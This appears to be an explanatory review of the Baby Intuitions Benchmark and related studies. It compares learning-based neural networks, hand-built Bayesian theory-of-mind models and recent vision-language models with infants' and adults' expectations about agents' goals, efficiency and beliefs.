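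Networks are likely to have larger standardised effects than infants for reasons unrelated to common sense. Infants get bored or distracted, and this variation shrinks their standardised differences. On the Efficient-Agent Task, for example, the networks' effect was in the same direction as the infants' but larger, and the error measure counts that difference as error.

Sampling noise in the infant data also limits how far any model could beat the dummy. If infants had no expectations, the F values from the six tasks would still average about 1 by chance, and the actual average was just under 3. By a rough calculation, about a third of the squared size of the infants' effects is noise. Even a perfect model of what 11-month-olds expect would therefore have an error of about 0.08, not far below the dummy's 0.143. The analysis was also unplanned. A fairer version would rescale each network's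 effects by a single factor before comparing them with the infants', so that the result depended on the pattern across tasks.

The direction of the effects is more informative. Infants showed a reliable effect on two tasks, one about efficient paths and one about goals. All three networks showed an effect in the same direction as infants on the efficient-path task. On the goal task, BC-MLP showed the opposite effect and the other two showed no reliable effect. A news item from the university association AAU reported that the models "showed no such evidence" of understanding the motivations behind actions, which is a broader claim than these results support.

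On the other four tasks, a better BIB score does not make a network more like infants. The model in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) scored above 95% on all six tasks, but infants did not look reliably longer at the unexpected outcome in any of those four. Some of these null results may be due to the videos, in which case a high score could still reflect what infants know, but showing this would take a separate argument. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* argues more generally that a benchmark needs an explicit case for why its tasks measure the ability in question.

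### Two versions of the Inefficient-Agent Task

The team's two papers seem to disagree about whether the networks predict efficient action from agents that have behaved irrationally. In 2021 Gandhi and colleagues wrote that the networks over-generalised efficiency to these agents, but in 2023 Stojnić and colleagues wrote that the networks did not attribute rational action to them.

The papers used different pairs of videos. In the 2021 pair, both videos show an inefficient path and only the agents' histories differ. The two recurrent networks scored 50% and 57%, so the agent's history had little effect on which video produced the larger error. The infants' pair shows one formerly inefficient agent taking either an efficient or an inefficient path. In the earlier version of their paper, Stojnić and colleagues describe this pair explicitly and report that the networks' error was larger when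 the agent took the efficient path.

The same network can produce both results. Suppose its error is 5 whenever an agent takes an inefficient path, whatever the agent's history, and 6 when a formerly inefficient agent takes an efficient one. It would then be at chance on the 2021 pair and have a lower error on the inefficient path in the 2023 pair. This could happen because the networks were never trained on inefficient agents, so a history of inefficient actions might make all their later predictions worse. The 2021 evidence therefore did not fully support the complaint. Testing whether a network predicts that an agent will be efficient requires showing it that agent taking an efficient path, as the 2023 pair does.

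The same mix-up affects the two later networks. On the 2021 pair, Hein and Diepold's transformer scored 34.1% and IRENE scored 85.7%, and each team considered its result close to the infants'. Hein and Diepold's claim is better supported. Infants did not see the 2021 pair, but their extra looking at inefficient paths did not differ reliably between the efficient and the inefficient agent. An observer who reacted equally to both agents would score about 50%, which is 16 points from the transformer's score and 36 points from IRENE's.

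The transformer is probably closer to succeeding than its score suggests, because pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how large a difference is. Hein and Diepold found that the transformer's average surprise was almost the same for both agents. The two histories produced different activity in the network's lower layers, but the difference almost disappeared in the higher ones. They attribute the small remaining gap to the lack of inefficient agents in training.

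Bortoletto and colleagues rely on a chart in which IRENE's result points in the same direction as the infants'. However, the chart appears to show two different comparisons. The infants' result compares their responses to one agent's efficient and inefficient paths, while IRENE's compares its responses to two agents' inefficient paths. IRENE's high score means that it shows less surprise at inefficiency from an agent that has been inefficient before, whereas Stojnić and colleagues think infants expect efficiency even from that agent.

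The infant data are too weak to settle the question. Infants' preference for looking at the inefficient path was somewhat larger for the efficient agent. If that difference is real, an infant-like score would be a little above 50%, and IRENE also scored above 50%.

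## Built-in knowledge and the case for machine theory of mind

When the infant study came out in 2023, Lake argued in AAU's news item that AI will need infants' basic abilities to recognise what others want and prefer if it is to have the flexible common sense of human adults. He doesn't say how machines should get these abilities, and Stojnić and colleagues also leave this open, allowing for either "learning-driven or engineered approaches". They say infants' foundational knowledge reflects our evolutionary inheritance, but BIB can't confirm that, because 11-month-olds have already had most of a year to learn.

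The team tested only learning-driven networks. Bayesian models had done well on similar tasks, but Stojnić and colleagues thought it would be hard to extend them to BIB because a video doesn't come with labels identifying which shape is the agent and which are the objects. A group at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, including Lake's earlier co-author Joshua Tenenbaum, had built such a model in 2022. It performed nearly perfectly, and it avoided the labelling problem because it didn't use the videos.

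### How the Bayesian model works

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the model in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. It uses Bayesian inverse planning, which assumes that agents plan fairly rationally and infers which goals best explain their actions. The model is hierarchical because it also learns a particular agent's preferences and efficiency over several trials.

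Each agent has a set of preference probabilities, one for each object. Before the first trial, the model treats every possible set as equally likely. Each agent also has an efficiency, β, and the prior mildly favours efficient agents over random ones. On each trial, the agent picks a goal according to its preferences and then chooses its moves by the rule

probability of action *a* in state *s* ∝ exp(β × *Q*(*s*, *a*)).

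*Q* is minus the length of the shortest route to the goal that begins with that action. A straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step has length √2. If β were 0, the agent would move at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably the agent takes the best step. The model allows five values of β between 0.2 and 0.8.

Suppose that at each step an agent can either continue towards the heart or take a wrong step that adds 2 to the cost of the trip. With β at 0.8, it is about five times as likely to take the right step as the wrong one, compared with only 1.5 times as likely with β at 0.2. After six right steps in a row, the evidence favours the higher value by about seven to one.

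Preferences are simpler. With two objects, the predicted probability that an agent will go to the heart is

(times it chose the heart + 1) ÷ (trials seen + 2).

This probability is 0.5 at the start and 0.9 after eight visits to the heart. A new agent has its own preferences, so the probability for that agent is still 0.5.

At test, the model's main measure of surprise is how far these probabilities shift as the agent moves. If the agent goes to the heart again, the heart's probability rises from 0.9 to nearly 1, a shift of 0.1. If it goes to the disc, the shift is 0.9. In the Multi-Agent Task, a new agent that goes to the disc produces a shift of 0.5, which is less surprising than the same choice by the original agent. In the Inaccessible-Goal Task, before the test begins, the model rules out any object the agent can't reach. Because the heart is walled in, the disc already has a probability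 of 1, so the agent's switch causes no surprise.

The model also measures how far its estimate of the agent's efficiency shifts and how poorly the model as a whole explains what happened. It converts each of the three measures into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies them, so one big surprise is enough to make a video implausible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report pairwise accuracies of 96.0% on the efficiency tasks, 98.5% on the Instrumental-Action Task, 99.2% on the Multi-Agent Task and 99.7% on both the Goal-Directed and Inaccessible-Goal Tasks. Their model also scored 99.7% on the instrumental variant with a blocking barrier, where the 2021 networks had done little better than chance.

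### What the designers supplied

The model reads the position and identity of every item from the data files that accompany BIB's videos. This advantage can't fully explain its performance, since IRENE used the same files and scored at chance on the Goal-Directed Task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a version of their model that extracted the items from 3D images performed similarly on DARPA's edition of BIB, though they give no figures.

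The rules of the environment, which the team wrote by hand, helped more. One rule was that a key in a lock removes the barrier. Given that rule, a planner includes a trip to the key only when it is part of the most efficient route. The neural networks had to learn what the key does from 4,000 training episodes, and they mostly failed. The team also smoothed zigzag movements in the data into diagonals and dropped the frames in which the barrier fades.

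The Goal-Directed Task poses a further problem because the model's possible goals are all objects. The model cannot represent an agent that likes the upper left corner, so its score of 99.7% follows almost directly from an assumption its designers made. Infants may make the same assumption, but the score is not evidence that they do.

The team also tuned the conversion from surprise to plausibility on 220 synthetic episodes. Some had implausible endings, which BIB's own training data lack. This tuning probably matters less than it seems, because pairwise accuracy depends only on which video is rated less plausible. If two videos differ on just one measure, any sensible tuning will put them in the same order. The tuning matters when the measures conflict, but the paper doesn't show how often that happens because the team left tests of the separate measures for a later version.

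In reply to such objections, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that these models take more conceptual and engineering work, especially in more realistic environments. But they argue that the models need little or no training and generalise well within the environment they were designed for. They also think the models explain more, because their parts correspond to familiar ideas such as preferences and goals.

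The Inefficient-Agent Task illustrates this last advantage. After eight trials of needless curves, the model lowers its estimate of the agent's efficiency, so more curves are no longer very surprising under the model. It therefore scored 96.6% on the 2021 version of the task. Stojnić and colleagues later suggested that infants expect even this agent to be efficient in new surroundings. If they are right, the model differs from infants, probably because it gives each agent a single level of efficiency that carries over between settings. Researchers could change that assumption and compare the model with infants again. The cause of a similar mismatch would be much harder to find in a neural network.

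### The same contest on AGENT

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches more evenly. The benchmark came out at about the same time as BIB and also draws on infant experiments. It has 8,400 short 3D animations in which an agent jumps over walls, climbs ramps and crosses gaps to reach objects. Some trials test whether an observer can infer a hidden obstacle from an agent's detour, or how much an agent wants something from the effort it makes.

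The team compared a Bayesian model, BIPaCK, with ToMnet-G, which extends the network that BIB's first three networks were based on. Both received the true positions and types of everything in the scene, so neither had to interpret the images. When the training set included every type of trial, BIPaCK ranked 96% of the pairs correctly and ToMnet-G 90%. Individual adults averaged 91%.

The gap widened when the team left some types of trial out of training. On those types, BIPaCK scored 94% and ToMnet-G scored 65%. When the team left out a whole scenario, the scores were 94% and 71%. In one type of trial, the surprising video shows the agent passing through a solid wall. Without that type in its training, ToMnet-G ranked 5% of the pairs correctly, so it nearly always rated walking through the wall as less surprising.

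BIPaCK includes a physics engine and a planner, and Shu and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes goals are objects. The result is good evidence that such assumptions help when training data are narrow, but it doesn't show that a network trained on broader data couldn't learn them. Shu and colleagues suggest training on a wider variety of scenes as one way to improve ToMnet-G. Like Stojnić and colleagues, they conclude that a model must either learn or start with an understanding of how agents plan.

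### Social groups, beliefs and helping

Lake and Dillon's next benchmark went beyond single agents. In *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) added eight tasks in BIB's format, each with 1,000 episodes, and twelve new training tasks. They tested one model on the new tasks, a transformer that predicts the next video frame pixel by pixel and had no data files or built-in assumptions about agents.

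| Task | Outcome labelled expected | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Approach: Social | An agent copies the movements of the agent it approached earlier | 38.6 |
| Approach: Instrumental | Copying is less expected here, because the same movement could be a direct route to an object | 50.2 |
| Object Goal: Agent | A shape that moves by itself goes to the same object as before | 40.8 |
| Object Goal: Object | A shape that a spinner knocks into motion goes to the same place as before | 53.5 |
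| True Belief | An agent that saw its object change rooms looks in the new room | 97.5 |
| False Belief | An agent that was away at the time looks in the old room | 2.4 |
| Helping | An agent approaches its helper rather than a bystander | 60.7 |
| Hindering | An agent approaches a bystander rather than the one that hindered it | 58.3 |

The two belief scores add up to almost exactly 100%. The transformer predicted that the agent would go wherever the object really was, regardless of what the agent had seen. Li and colleagues note that the transformer may have failed to learn about beliefs, or merely failed to learn that a wall can block an agent's view.

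The Hindering score may understate what the model had learned. In one example, the model correctly predicted that the agent would approach the bystander but drew the agent at the wrong corner, which a pixel-based score counts as an error.

The same transformer scored 73.7% on BIB's Goal-Directed Task, well above the 2021 networks' scores, but only 21.4% on the instrumental variant with a blocking barrier. It often predicted that the barrier would fade before the agent reached the lock. Li and colleagues think it learned how many frames usually pass before the barrier fades, much as Hein and Diepold's transformer seems to have done.

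Li and colleagues did not show the new videos to infants. They based their labels on earlier studies, some of which tested something different. For the helping tasks, for instance, they describe an experiment that measured which puppet ten-month-olds reached for, but the tasks are about which agent another agent will approach. The Approach: Instrumental label relies partly on unpublished research. Infants had matched BIB's labels on only two of six tasks, so treating the new labels as a record of what infants expect would be unwise.

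The paper, on which Lake is the last author, is more specific about what to do next than his 2023 statement. It recommends combining more realistic training data, such as recordings from cameras worn by infants, with models that have some of infants' biases built in. It also warns that Bayesian models such as BIPaCK and Zhi-Xuan's do well on synthetic benchmarks whose assumptions are similar to their own, but may do worse in real situations.

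### Tests of larger models

In March 2023, Dillon told Washington Square News, in *Babies and AI go head to head in new NYU study*, that AI still couldn't understand rich scenes with many agents. Her study couldn't establish that for AI in general, because it tested only three small networks, two of them with fewer than a million parameters, which don't represent today's models. No one appears to have published a test of a current multimodal or video model on BIB itself.

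The closest recent test adapts Woodward's experiment. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Shimon Ullman (not Lake's co-author Tomer Ullman) showed short videos to 200 adults and eight vision-language models (2025), and later updated the paper with newer models. In half of the videos, an animate actor, such as a girl or a dog, goes to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum knocks something inanimate, such as a ball, towards one of the objects. The objects then swap places, and the viewer chooses between two pictures of what happens next.

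Treger and Ullman scored viewers as correct when they predicted that an animate actor would go to the same object and an inanimate actor to the same place. The table converts these scores into how often each viewer predicted the same object, so that the difference between the two columns shows how well the viewer told the two kinds of actor apart.

| Viewer | Same object, animate actor (%) | Same object, inanimate actor (%) |
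|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 19 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 40 |

The two older models at the bottom barely distinguished between a girl and a ball. All four newer models did distinguish between them, and Qwen 3.5 Plus did so more sharply than the adults. Claude Opus 4.6 had a strong bias towards the old place but was still much more likely to predict the same object for an animate actor than for an inanimate one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

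These results are encouraging for models that learn from data, but the test is easier than BIB in one important way. A model that recognises a girl or a dog can use what it has learned about girls and dogs, much of it from text, whereas an observer of BIB's plain shapes can use only their movements. The question also has no obvious right answer, since a quarter of the adults expected the animate actor to return to the old place.

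Puzzles with keys and doors come closer to BIB's Instrumental-Action Task. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) showed people and models a player moving through a maze and asked which gem it was after. On four of the five versions, including one with two players working together, the judgments of OpenAI's o3 correlated with people's at 0.73 to 0.81, about as closely as two halves of the human sample agreed with each other. The correlation fell to 0.52 when the instructions said a key could open several doors.

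The same team built a hybrid, LIRAS, that addresses one of the objections to Zhi-Xuan's model. A language model reads the instructions, writes the rules of the environment and identifies what is in each square of the grid. A Bayesian planner then infers the player's goal. LIRAS scored 0.75 on the puzzle with reusable keys. On another task, which required inferring how much an astronaut valued different packages, it scored 0.87 and o3 scored 0.33. When the team kept the written rules but had the language model draw the inference itself, the score dropped to 0.20, so the higher score depended on the planner. LIRAS still needs someone to state the rules and possible actions in words, whereas infants watching BIB get no instructions.

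A third test uses animated shapes that push objects around and help or obstruct each other. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that people identified the shapes' goals 78% of the time and their relationships 89% of the time. A Bayesian model with a physics engine came close to people in most kinds of scene and did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its main weakness was scenes in which two agents wanted the same object in different places. It identified their goals 59% of the time, compared with 76% for people, often because it wrongly inferred that a competitor was deliberately obstructing the other agent.

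Written false-belief stories put the standard test of beliefs into words, so a model can answer correctly without being able to recognise a goal from movement. Success on the stories is also hard to interpret. According to *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026), language models solve one such classic task with general mechanisms for detecting divergence, which need not be specific to minds.

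### Can machines learn what infants know?

The best case for learning from video comes from physics. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) describes V-JEPA, a network with no programmed rules about objects. It learns from ordinary videos by predicting an abstract summary of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. The researchers use its prediction error as a measure of surprise, as BIB's designers did.

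It is less clear that video alone teaches a model about other people. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) compared models with people's judgments of which social scenes are alike. A language model given only captions matched these judgments better than any video model. The video models improved after further training on human judgments, which suggests that they could learn what people notice in such scenes but had not learned it from video alone.

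Treger and Ullman tried a middle course, in which a network learns a simple concept first and then uses it to learn a harder task. They trained two similar networks on picture sequences like their test videos. Both networks saw whether the actor could move by itself, but one first learned to sort actors into animate and inanimate. After 640 training examples of the prediction task, the network that had learned to sort actors was almost perfect at predicting where an actor would go. The other reached about 60% with the same number of examples and 85% with the largest training set.

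The order of learning may not fully explain the first network's success. That network also had extra training in telling animate from inanimate actors, and this distinction determined the right answer in these sequences. No one sorts actors into these categories for infants. But the network learned the distinction from examples of movement, after only 20 passes through a small training set, so the engineers did not have to write it in as a rule.
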